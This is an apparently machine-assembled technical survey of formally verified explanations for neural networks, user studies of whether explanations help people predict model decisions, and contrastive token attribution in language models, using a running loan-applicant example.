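A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the network's answer, so dropping any one of them removes the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can flip the answer if we change their values and keep the rest fixed.

The second lender approves applicant P, who has debt 1 and one missed payment, because f = 4 − 3 × ReLU(x1 − 2) − x2 equals 3. High debt or many missed payments alone would be enough for a refusal, so P's only sufficient reason contains both features, even though the gradient for debt at P is zero. P has two contrastive explanations, debt alone and missed payments alone. The lender refuses applicant Q for 4.5 missed payments, which are a sufficient reason by themselves, and debt appears in neither kind of explanation for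 Q.

Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If they shared none, we could flip the answer by changing the contrastive features while the sufficient ones kept their values. But those values guarantee the answer, so this is impossible.

For an applicant with debt 5 and five missed payments, either the debt or the missed payments alone would guarantee a refusal, so there are two sufficient reasons of one feature each. The only contrastive explanation contains both features, because the applicant has to improve both to get approval. In general, the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and this also holds with the two terms swapped.

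Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, used a generalised form of this duality to compute adversarial examples from explanations and vice versa. An adversarial example flips the answer by changing some of the features, so any sufficient reason that holds over the same range of changes must include at least one of the changed features. If changing a single feature is enough to flip the answer, that feature belongs to every such sufficient reason, even if its gradient is small.

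### Searching for a counterexample

To check whether a set of features is sufficient, a solver looks for a counterexample. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, describes the solver's input as a formula that combines the network's arithmetic, the permitted range of each feature, the values of the fixed features and the condition that the network gives a different answer. If no input to the network satisfies the formula, the set is sufficient. Otherwise the solver returns an input that does, which is a counterfactual.

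Suppose we fix P's one missed payment and ask whether any debt from 0 to 5 leads to a refusal. The solver can consider the two states of the first hidden unit separately:

- If the unit is off, debt is at most 2 and f is 3, so the lender never refuses.
- If the unit is on, f is 9 − 3 × x1, which is zero or less once debt reaches 3.

The solver might return debt 4 as its counterexample. The number of cases can double with each hidden unit that might be either on or off. Practical solvers therefore calculate bounds on the logit difference, which often rule out many cases at once, and split a case only when the bounds don't settle it.

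Every known method for proving an explanation correct can take exponential time in the worst case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has any input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Once such an input is found, it can be checked quickly by running the network. But proving that a set of features is sufficient for a prediction means showing that no input with the same values for those features gets a different prediction, and there is no known way to give a short proof of this in general.

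Finding a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed takes about one such check per feature. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still, because there can be exponentially many candidates.

Relaxing the guarantee to a probability can shorten an explanation, but it doesn't make the search easier. With P's debt fixed at 1 and missed payments spread evenly from 0 to 5, the lender approves 80% of the time, so debt alone would meet a 75% target. A solver can refute a strict guarantee with one counterexample, but to check a probability it must measure the share of inputs that keep the answer. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) studies classifiers made of logic gates, which neural networks can imitate. It proves that deciding whether some set of at most k features fixes the answer with a given probability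 is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains NP and that most researchers believe is much larger.

### Explaining images pixel by pixel

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied sufficient reasons to image classifiers, with a limit ε on how much each pixel can change. Its program goes through the pixels in order. For each one, it uses a solver to check whether the classifier's answer can change when that pixel and all the pixels already left out of the explanation vary by up to ε while the rest stay fixed. If the answer can't change, the program leaves the current pixel out too. If it can, the program keeps the pixel in the explanation and stores the counterfactual. The program also keeps the pixel if the solver runs out of time, so the explanation remains correct but may be longer than necessary.

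The limit ε matters a good deal, as P's case shows:

| Largest change allowed in each feature | P's sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 | No feature has to stay fixed |
| From 1.5 to just under 2 | Debt alone, or missed payments alone |
| From 2 to just under 3 | Debt alone |
| 3 or more | Debt and missed payments together |

With a limit of 1.8, the result also depends on the order in which the program tries to release the features. It can release debt or missed payments but not both, so it keeps whichever it tries second. Either explanation is correct, but a reader who sees only one might conclude that the feature it leaves out doesn't matter.

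VeriX first tests the pixels that least influence the network's confidence, which tends to give shorter explanations. For MNIST digits and changes of up to 5%, it kept an average of 181 of the 784 pixels, compared with 294 when the order was random, and took 175 seconds per image. For GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs, it kept 357 pixels and took 854 seconds, although the allowed change was only 0.5%.

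The explanations often include black background pixels. For example, certain pixels may have to stay black to guarantee that a digit is a 2, because white pixels there would turn it into another digit. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives all of these pixels a score of zero.

Wu and colleagues also tested explanations from Anchors, which finds rules by sampling altered inputs. They kept the pixels that Anchors had selected and replaced the rest with parts of other images, 1,000 times per image. Only 37 of 100 MNIST explanations and 15 of 100 GTSRB explanations preserved the answer every time, so high precision on samples isn't a guarantee. The paper's table lists 100% for VeriX beside these figures, but VeriX's guarantee covers only changes of up to 5% or 0.5%. Replacing the background is a much larger change, and VeriX's explanations might fail that test too.

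### Shorter explanations in less time

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, present a program called VeriX+ with two main improvements. VeriX+ ranks each pixel by a bound on how far the predicted class's score could fall if that pixel changed by up to ε. It also tests pixels in batches, and splits a batch in half only if the solver can't release all of it.

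| Network | VeriX | VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 187 pixels, 92 s | 180 pixels, 28 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 106 pixels, 439 s | 101 pixels, 42 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529 pixels, 615 s | 334 pixels, 150 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569 pixels, 1,898 s | 356 pixels, 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 pixels, 438 s | 466 pixels, 239 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 pixels, 1,617 s | 554 pixels, 371 s |

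The time savings are large, but the CIFAR-10 explanations still contain about half of each image's 1,024 pixels, so a reader learns little from them about what the network relies on.

An explanation's length can be informative even when its list of pixels is not. For the fully connected MNIST network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct answers and 399 for mistakes. This fits Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's finding that misclassified inputs tend to lie near the boundary, where more pixels must be fixed to keep the network's answer from changing. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect MNIST answers, a simple classifier that used explanation length and softmax confidence separated them with 82% accuracy.

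*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) releases many features at once without testing them in a fixed order. This is risky because two features can each be harmless alone but flip the answer together, like P's debt and missed payments when the limit is 1.8. FAME avoids this by calculating the most that releasing each feature could push the output toward a different answer, then releasing only a set whose total push is too small to change the answer.

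For P, the program can replace f with the simpler formula 4 − 0.86 × x1 − x2, which is never higher than f within the allowed range. This formula gives P a score of 2.14, so changes to the features can lower the score by at most 2.14 in total. Raising debt by 1.8 lowers it by about 1.5, and raising missed payments by 1.8 lowers it by 1.8. Either change alone stays within the limit, but both together exceed it, so the program releases only one feature. It then recalculates the bounds for the features that are still fixed and tries to release more.

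On a convolutional GTSRB network, FAME produced explanations of 322 features in 7 seconds, compared with 338 features in 185 seconds for VeriX+. Boumazouza and colleagues report that FAME's explanations are consistently smaller, but on the fully connected GTSRB network they were larger, at 333 features against 313, although FAME was still about ten times faster. FAME's explanations may also contain features that an exact solver could remove, so the program can pass them to VeriX+ for a final check.

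### From single points to boxes

A sufficient reason fixes features at exact values, so it often covers very little of a decision region. P's sufficient reason covers only applicants identical to P. Q's covers everyone with exactly 4.5 missed payments, which is a line of zero area through the refusal region.

An interval explanation replaces the exact values with ranges and so covers a box. A program can widen one feature's range as far as the answer allows, then widen the next. For P, the result again depends on the order:

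- If the program widens missed payments first, it gets "debt up to 2, missed payments below 4".
- If it widens debt first, it gets "debt below 3, missed payments up to 1".

Both boxes guarantee approval, and neither contains the other. The first covers 75% of the approval region and the second only 28%. Kolárik and colleagues point out that this method usually gives wider ranges to features early in the order and typically doesn't find the box with the largest volume. A reader of the second box could easily think that two missed payments would endanger P's approval.

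Both boxes touch the boundary, so the program can't widen either of them. Like any rule with one feature per condition, neither can follow the slanted edge.

### Conditions that combine features

In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues allow explanations of any shape. A space explanation is any formula about the features that guarantees the network's answer. The researchers generate these formulas from the solver's proof using Craig interpolation, a technique from logic.

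When two statements, A and B, can't both be true, a Craig interpolant is a statement that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only the variables they share. Here A describes one applicant, and B is the claim that the network gives a different answer for some permitted input. The interpolant is then a condition on the input features that the applicant meets and that guarantees the same answer for every permitted input that meets it.

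For P, the argument has two cases. With the first hidden unit off, a refusal requires x2 to be at least 4, and P's x2 is 1. With the unit on, a refusal requires 3 × x1 + x2 to be at least 10, and P's total is 4. An interpolant can place its limits anywhere in these gaps:

| Limits | Conditions that guarantee approval | Share of the approval region |
|---|---|---|
| At P's own values | x2 ≤ 1 and 3 × x1 + x2 ≤ 4 | 11% |
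| Halfway | x2 ≤ 2.5 and 3 × x1 + x2 ≤ 7 | 45% |
| At the boundary | x2 < 4 and 3 × x1 + x2 < 10 | 100% |

All three explanations are provably correct, but only the last reaches the boundary. Whether an explanation reaches it also depends on the proof. A solver could instead rule out the case where the unit is on by using the fact that P's debt is below 2. The interpolant with the widest limits would then be "x1 < 2 and x2 < 4", which leaves out the slanted edge.

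Labbaf and colleagues tested several interpolation algorithms on three networks. The table gives average results for the one called "weak", which places its limits towards the boundary. The last column gives the results after they removed conditions until all the remaining ones were necessary.

| Network | Input features | Hidden units | Conditions | Time | After full reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
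| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 51 | 0.04 s | 6.4 conditions, 8 s |
| Obesity level | 15 | 40 | 46 | 0.30 s | Timed out |
| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 209 | 10.4 s | Timed out |

The time limit was two hours per dataset, or an average of 144 seconds for each of the 50 examples in the obesity and MNIST sets. A quicker reduction, which may leave some unnecessary conditions, shortened the obesity formulas only from 46 to 42 conditions and also timed out on MNIST. Depending on the algorithm, the program's output for MNIST ranged from just the original image to formulas with an average of 67,331 conditions.

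Reducing a formula makes it easier to read and can also make it cover more of the decision region, because removing a condition can let in more inputs. Full reduction made the heart attack formulas much shorter, but it timed out on the other two networks.

For the heart attack network, interval explanations had only 9 conditions, but took 40 solver calls and left about a fifth of the features fixed at the patient's exact values. The space explanations needed one call and fixed none. Labbaf and colleagues compared the two kinds and found that neither contained the other. They call their space explanations more meaningful than earlier ones, but didn't test this with readers. A formula with 51 conditions, each of which may combine several medical measurements, isn't obviously easier to understand than an interval explanation with 9.

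Explanations are easier to read when they vary only two features and fix the rest. For the heart attack network, this gave about nine conditions after full reduction, and the plotted explanations closely followed even curved parts of the boundary. One explanation shows high risk for older patients with lower blood pressure. The researchers say this resembles a real-world pattern, but the proof covers only the network's behavior, and only for people whose other 11 measurements match the patient's exactly.

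### What size of network the methods reach

VeriX makes at least one query per pixel, so its running time rose steeply when Labbaf and colleagues enlarged MNIST images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels. Their own program makes only one query and was much less sensitive to image size, but it slowed more than VeriX as they increased the number of hidden layers from one to four.

One way to reduce the work is to analyse a smaller network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) build a reduced network so that any explanation proved sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. They restore detail to the reduced network only as needed. A user can stop early with a correct explanation that may include unnecessary features, or continue until no feature can be removed.

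The largest network in these experiments is a seven-layer image classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units and 17 million parameters. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, took it from research on training networks that are easier to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size could be harder to verify. They gave the solver 60 seconds per question. The standard method took about four hours per MNIST image and seven per CIFAR-10 image. It kept 452 of the 784 MNIST pixels but found no counterfactuals, so it kept each pixel only because the solver ran out of time.

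Their remedy is to separate what the solver knows from what it doesn't. They divide the pixels into three groups:

- *invariants*, which the solver has proved it can release
- *counterfactuals*, for which it has found a change that flips the answer
- *unknowns*, for which it ran out of time

The program lets the unknown pixels vary while it tests the others. The standard method fixes them, which keeps the search in a range where the solver can neither prove that the answer stays the same nor find a change that flips it. With the new method, the average MNIST explanation took 74 minutes and contained 207 counterfactual pixels and 249 unknown ones. The average CIFAR-10 explanation took 109 minutes and contained 467 counterfactual features and 266 unknown ones.

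This is a clear improvement, although the results for this network cover only three images from each dataset. A pixel labeled counterfactual flips the answer when it is changed along with released and unknown pixels, so it might not flip the answer alone, and other sufficient reasons might not include it. With 249 pixels unresolved, the explanation is still correct, but nobody knows how close it is to the shortest one.

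Boumazouza and colleagues report what they believe are the first formal explanations for a residual network (one with connections that skip layers) trained on CIFAR-10. By 2026, formal methods could handle some networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but on small images and often without determining which features were necessary.

### Proofs about inputs that never occur

A guarantee over every permitted input covers combinations of input values that no real person or photograph would have. Wu and colleagues criticise earlier formal explanations for this coverage, which they call unnecessary and unrealistic.

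A statement that holds for all inputs also holds for the real ones, so the objection doesn't make a proof wrong. But including impossible inputs can make the explanation longer. Suppose a law prevents anyone from owing more than $28,000. If P's missed payments stay at 1, f can't fall below 0.6, so P's missed payments alone guarantee approval. A solver without this limit would keep P's debt in the explanation because of applicants who can't exist, and its counterfactual, with debt 4, wouldn't help P.

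Limiting each feature's change to ε excludes only some unrealistic inputs, because independent changes to hundreds of pixels can still produce noise that no camera would record. The limit also excludes larger changes that do occur, such as a different background, so a small ε can give a short explanation that doesn't cover the changes a reader has in mind.

A lender could avoid much of this by adding known facts to the solver's formula, such as the legal limit on debt or a fixed relation between debt and interest. This is practical for tables with a few well-understood features. For photographs, nobody has an exact formula that separates realistic images from unrealistic ones. Using a second network to define realistic images would make the proof depend on that network's mistakes as well.

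## Do explanations help people predict where a decision changes?

In some experiments, explanations have helped people predict a model's answers, but a method that works with one dataset or test often fails with another. A person who has learned where a network's decision boundary lies should be able to predict its answers for new inputs and changed versions of an input. A model is called simulatable if people can make these predictions.

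### Two tests of prediction

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tests in 2017. In forward simulation, people predict the model's answer for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's answer and an explanation, then say how to change the input to get a different answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead gave people the changed input and asked them to predict the model's answer, which is easier to do on a large scale.

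The second lender approves applicant P, who has debt 1 and one missed payment. A forward question might be whether the lender approves a new applicant with debt 2.5 and two missed payments. The lender does, with a score of 0.5. A counterfactual question in Hase and Bansal's version might be what happens if P's debt rises to 4. The lender then refuses P, so the boundary lies somewhere between the two versions of P.

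Someone who saw only P's gradient, (0, −1), would wrongly conclude that the extra debt makes no difference. Someone who saw the rule "approve if debt is below 2 and missed payments are below 4" would know that the rule no longer applies, but not whether the lender would refuse.

Forward simulation is trivial if people see an explanation of the same input for which they have to predict the model's answer. LIME's display includes the predicted probability, and an Anchors rule ends with the answer, so people could score well by reading off the answer without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal point out that three earlier studies tested people on the same inputs that had been explained to them.

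People can also score well by knowing the right answer. If a network is 83% accurate, someone who always gives the correct label agrees with it 83% of the time without learning anything about it. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of inputs that the network had classified correctly and incorrectly, which lowers that person's expected score to 50%. In their counterfactual test, the network's answer had a 50% chance of staying the same after each input was changed.

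### Five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses. One task was to predict how a model would classify excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a table of personal data and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

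- LIME, with the weights of five features
- Anchors, with a rule that nearly guarantees the answer
- a prototype method, with the most similar of a set of stored examples and the features that matter most for the similarity
- a boundary path, which changes the input step by step until the answer flips and gives the gap between the two class scores at each step
- a combination of all four

In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's answers for changed inputs before and after seeing explanations of its original answers.

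| Explanation | Text | Table | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Boundary path | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

*Change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points. The first two columns group the responses by type of data, and the last two group the same responses by test.*

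Only LIME's gain on the tabular data (p = 0.014) and the prototype method's gain on the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one result with p < 0.05, so either gain could be a false positive. The 95% confidence intervals extended 8 to 13 points in each direction, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

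Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone. But the students also saw the same material twice, and no group saw it again without explanations, so practice could account for some of the gains. The prototype result is also harder to interpret because the prototype method is itself a network, and those students were predicting a model designed to classify inputs by comparing them with stored examples.

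The boundary path is the only one of the four basic methods that shows a crossing of the boundary, but it gave no clear benefit. One test item suggests why. The model classified a review as positive, but classified a changed version as negative after "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced. The boundary path also replaced three words to reach a negative answer, but only two of them were among these three, and the replacements were different. Students couldn't easily tell whether the two changes were similar in the ways that affected the model's answer. The Anchors rule required the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME gave all three words tiny weights. After students saw explanations, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

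The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer. LIME and the combination got the highest ratings, although the combination brought no clear improvement. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points on tabular data. Ratings may be weakly related to accuracy, but high ratings are poor evidence that an explanation helps people predict.

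### Rules that let people say "I don't know"

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) had reported much better results for rules. The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They predicted a model's answers about income and re-arrest after prison, and a second model's answers to questions about two images. They could reply "I don't know", and the researchers asked them to predict only if they were very confident.

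The table gives precision (the share of people's predictions that were right), then coverage (the share of questions on which they made a prediction).

| Explanations seen | Income | Re-arrest | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8%, 79.6% | 83.1%, 63.5% | 61.5%, 39.8% | 68.4%, 30.8% |
| One from LIME | 68.3%, 89.2% | 98.1%, 55.4% | 57.5%, 71.5% | 76.3%, 54.2% |
| One from Anchors | 100%, 43.1% | 97.8%, 24.6% | 93.0%, 31.9% | 98.9%, 27.3% |
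| Two from LIME | 89.9%, 78.5% | 72.9%, 63.1% | – | – |
| Two from Anchors | 87.4%, 62.3% | 95.8%, 45.4% | – | – |

Participants who saw rules were usually more precise and also faster. After one explanation, they took 13 seconds per income prediction, compared with 28.5 seconds for those who saw LIME.

But the LIME group gave more correct answers in every comparison, as multiplying precision by coverage shows. After one explanation of an income prediction, they were right on about 61% of all questions and wrong on 28%. The Anchors group answered only 43% of the questions, all correctly. Which group did better depends on how harmful a mistake is. Hase and Bansal made their students answer every question so that the score wouldn't favour rules that apply to very few inputs, and in their study Anchors had no clear advantage.

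People could also achieve high precision here without knowing where the answer changes, because a rule describes where the answer stays the same and they can decline to answer everywhere else, including across the boundary. The rules become very narrow near the boundary. For one person whom the model gave a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, the Anchors rule needed nine conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule shows little except that the boundary is close, and that LIME may be more informative there.

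In a simulation with small neural networks, the explanation of each example was applied to a separate test set. Anchors rules were right 93% to 97% of the time, compared with 66% to 80% for LIME explanations applied to every input. However, the average rule covered 1.1% to 16.6% of the test set, depending on the dataset.

### Crossing the explanation's boundary instead of the network's

More recent studies suggest that neither form is generally better. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), participants predicted a detector's answers before and after seeing explanations. Neither SHAP nor Anchors produced a significant gain. Participants who saw LIME explanations did 13% worse than before (p = 0.006), yet users rated LIME the most useful of the three.

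In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with 340 participants. They trained small networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six features each. One group saw a decision tree that imitated the network, another saw the weights of a linear model, and a third saw a mixture of both. The researchers called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

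In the forward test, participants who had learned from a tree predicted 78.7% of the mushroom answers correctly when they could see the tree and 63.9% when they had to remember it. For wine, they predicted 74.8% and 63.9% correctly. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. Participants who had learned from weights predicted wine better from memory (72.3% to 63.9%), while those who had learned from a tree predicted mushrooms better when they could see the explanation (78.7% to 65.6%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the mushroom data is less linear.

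Anchors produced a small gain in Hase and Bansal's forward test, perhaps partly because rules are hard to remember. Students couldn't look back at the explanations during the test, and some said they found it hard to retain what they had learned.

In the counterfactual test, which followed Doshi-Velez and Kim's original proposal, participants had to flip the network's answer by changing one feature as little as possible. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. These scores aren't directly comparable with the forward scores, because guessing gives 50% in the forward test but probably less when someone has to choose both a feature and an amount.

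Participants who saw rules made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past a threshold in the tree. For example, someone who used the tree for P that splits at debt 2.67 might raise P's debt to 2.7, but the lender would still approve P. In simulations of the participants' reasoning, larger changes succeeded more often, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that the explanations' boundaries differed substantially from the networks'. They had selected the test inputs so that each explanation agreed with the network on 90% of them, so good fidelity on the original inputs didn't ensure that the boundary was in the right place.

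The experiment was still an easy case for explanations. The trees had at most three levels and the linear models at most six weights. Another 300 people didn't take part because they had failed a simple comprehension check. An image network's boundary would be far harder to explain.

### Examples on both sides of the boundary

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne describe four experiments in which participants studied an AI system's decisions with explanations, then predicted its decisions for new cases. In one task, the decision was whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. A counterfactual explanation gave the number of drinks that would have kept the driver under the limit, while a causal explanation gave the number that had put the driver over it. Another task concerned the safety of an unknown chemical,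 according to *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024).

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) cites this work as evidence that counterfactuals improve prediction, but the result it describes is that participants found them more satisfying. As the ratings of LIME show, how satisfying people find an explanation does not always match how accurately they predict with it.

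Examples that don't cross the boundary may be more useful. An alterfactual explanation shows that the answer stays the same when irrelevant features change. For applicant Q, whom the lender refuses because of 4.5 missed payments, an alterfactual could raise debt from 1 to 5 and show that the lender still refuses. A counterfactual would lower the missed payments to just under four.

*Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) compared alterfactuals with counterfactuals in a study of an image classifier with about 130 participants. Those who saw alterfactuals predicted the classifier's answers better than those who saw counterfactuals, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.042). Those who saw both kinds had a larger advantage over the counterfactual group (p = 0.006). However, the groups didn't differ significantly in how well they understood which features mattered. Alterfactuals may be easier to apply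 to new inputs because each one shows a whole direction of change that doesn't affect the decision, while a counterfactual shows only one point on the other side of the boundary.

### When people have nothing else to go on

Balancing the test inputs removes the benefit of knowing the right answers, but people's expectations can still affect their predictions. Baer, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by generating abstract curves for *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). A simulated AI labelled a curve "A" if it contained a particular kind of peak and "B" if it contained a valley. The curves also had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the explanation, a highlighted stretch of the curve, to find the one that determined the label.

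The researchers varied how much of the highlighting covered the right stretch. The 200 participants, about 50 in each group, made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

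People would score 50% by guessing, so an explanation that was 70% correct barely helped on average. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was not statistically conclusive. Every group saw highlighting, so the study can't show whether poor highlighting is worse than none.

Even with perfect highlighting, many participants scored close to chance. The highlighting showed where to look but not what separated the two classes, so participants had to work out the rule themselves. Of the 23 who got at least 80% right with this highlighting, only 12 could name the pattern.

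Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect highlighting.

Baer and colleagues simulated an AI that followed one simple rule without errors, rather than using a trained model. This let them control exactly how correct the explanations were, but the results may not carry over to real attributions, which can be wrong in other ways.

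### Language models in place of participants

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model make the predictions instead. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using four language models to predict the answers of text classifiers. Three kinds of explanation (LIME, written reasons and lists of concepts that the classifier uses) mostly improved the predictions slightly, but one of the four language models showed the opposite pattern.

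The main problem was that the language models could do the classification themselves. The classifier had misclassified half of the test inputs, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model scored over 70% when it was given only the task and the class names. It must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, perhaps because the same texts misled both. Explanations helped most clearly where the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

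Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that named the hidden class, for example "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it scored higher than every real concept method they tested. They recommend including a dummy in every such test, using several language models, and including more of the classifier's errors.

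Other automated tests have also found little benefit. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models predicted whether a change would raise an output, lower it or leave it about the same. They were right 53.3% of the time with SHAP values alone and 57.9% with an added written explanation, but the difference was not significant. Always answering "higher" would have scored 46.7%. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), specially trained language models explained their own behaviour, and their explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones.

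Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a model of how people reason with limited memory and time. Across 12 experimental conditions, the model's accuracy correlated closely with that of their participants in the forward test (0.91) and less closely in the counterfactual test (0.72). But they had fitted the model to the same participants' answers, so these correlations don't show that it could predict how well people would use a new kind of explanation.

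## Does the link hold for large language models?

A large language model makes a decision each time it adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Attribution can describe the boundary between two possible next tokens much as it does between two classes. The link is weaker for answers many tokens long. The rules researchers have extracted from inside these models predict internal features rather than answers.

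### The boundary between two tokens

At each step, the model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the final hidden vector. It multiplies this by an output vector for every token in its vocabulary to get the tokens' logits. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, write the difference between the logits of tokens i and j as:

logit difference = h · (w_i − w_j)

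Here h is the final hidden vector, and w_i and w_j are the output vectors for tokens i and j. The boundary between the tokens is the set of hidden vectors for which their logits are equal. It is flat, and its normal vector is w_i − w_j.

Suppose a lender gives a model an applicant's details followed by "Decision:", and the final hidden vector is (2, 1). The output vectors are (1, 2) for "approve", (2, 1) for "refuse" and (0, 3) for "review". The logits are then 4, 5 and 3, so "refuse" is the most probable token. The normal vector for "approve" against "refuse" is (−1, 1).

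If a change to the application moves the hidden vector to (2, 2.5), "approve" overtakes "refuse" by 7 to 6.5, but "review" now scores 7.5. Crossing the boundary between two tokens therefore doesn't guarantee that either becomes the most probable. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion pairs, so anyone explaining a choice has to decide which pair matters. Many systems also pick the next token at random according to the probabilities, so crossing a boundary where the most probable token changes doesn't necessarily change the text.

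### What changes when the input is text

Nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, the way a lender can raise an applicant's debt by $1. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and gradient methods calculate how the logits change with these numbers. A small step along the gradient usually leads to a list that belongs to no token, so the nearest boundary point is not a text anyone could write. People can only add, remove or replace tokens. Replacing one token in a 100-token prompt gives about 5 million possible prompts, and replacing two gives about 12 trillion.

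The local formulas also stop being linear in language models. A ReLU network has one linear formula for each activation region, but attention mixes information from earlier tokens using weights that depend on the text.

For example, suppose an attention step reads two tokens that carry the values x and 0, and their attention scores are also x and 0. The softmax gives the first token a share of e^x / (e^x + 1), and the output is x times that share. At x = 2 the share is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. At x = 1 the share and the output are both 0.73. Halving x from 2 to 1 more than halves the output, although no unit has switched on or off.

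An answer that is many tokens long has no single decision boundary. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so changing one token can change everything after it. The same decision can also be worded in many ways, such as "approved" or "we are happy to lend to you".

### Why one token and not another

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) adapted three attribution methods to explain why a model preferred one token, the target, to another, the foil. One method takes the gradient of the target's output minus the foil's and multiplies it by each input token's embedding. Another erases an input token and measures how much the difference between the two outputs changes.

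Given "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 predicted "barking". Ordinary attributions usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains little more than the "-ing". Contrastive attributions instead explain why the model preferred "barking" to a chosen alternative, called the foil. They highlight "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking". Subtracting the foil's logit also removes anything the model adds equally to both logits, which can distort the gradient of a single logit.

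Yin and Neubig tested the methods on pairs of sentences where grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive attributions generally gave such words higher scores than ordinary attributions, which did not always beat random scores. But the test is valid only if the model relies on the same word as a grammarian would, just as the ImageNet tests with boxes were valid only if the network relied on the object.

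Ten graduate students in machine learning tried to predict which of two easily confused tokens GPT-2 preferred. GPT-2 chose wrongly in half of the examples. Each row of the table covers 800 predictions.

| Explanation shown | Accuracy overall | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% |
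| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% |

Yin and Neubig report that both contrastive methods were significantly better than the ordinary versions, after adjusting for differences between participants and word pairs. But the contrastive versions produced only 13 and 12 more correct answers out of 800, and these gains were not statistically significant in a simple comparison of the percentages. When GPT-2 was wrong, participants did little better than guessing, whichever explanation they saw.

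Comparing up to 10,000 foils for the same target showed that foils with similar attributions often had something in common. When the target was "he", for example, female pronouns formed a group. The boundaries between one token and many others can therefore depend on the same words in the prompt, so a reader may not need a separate explanation for every pair.

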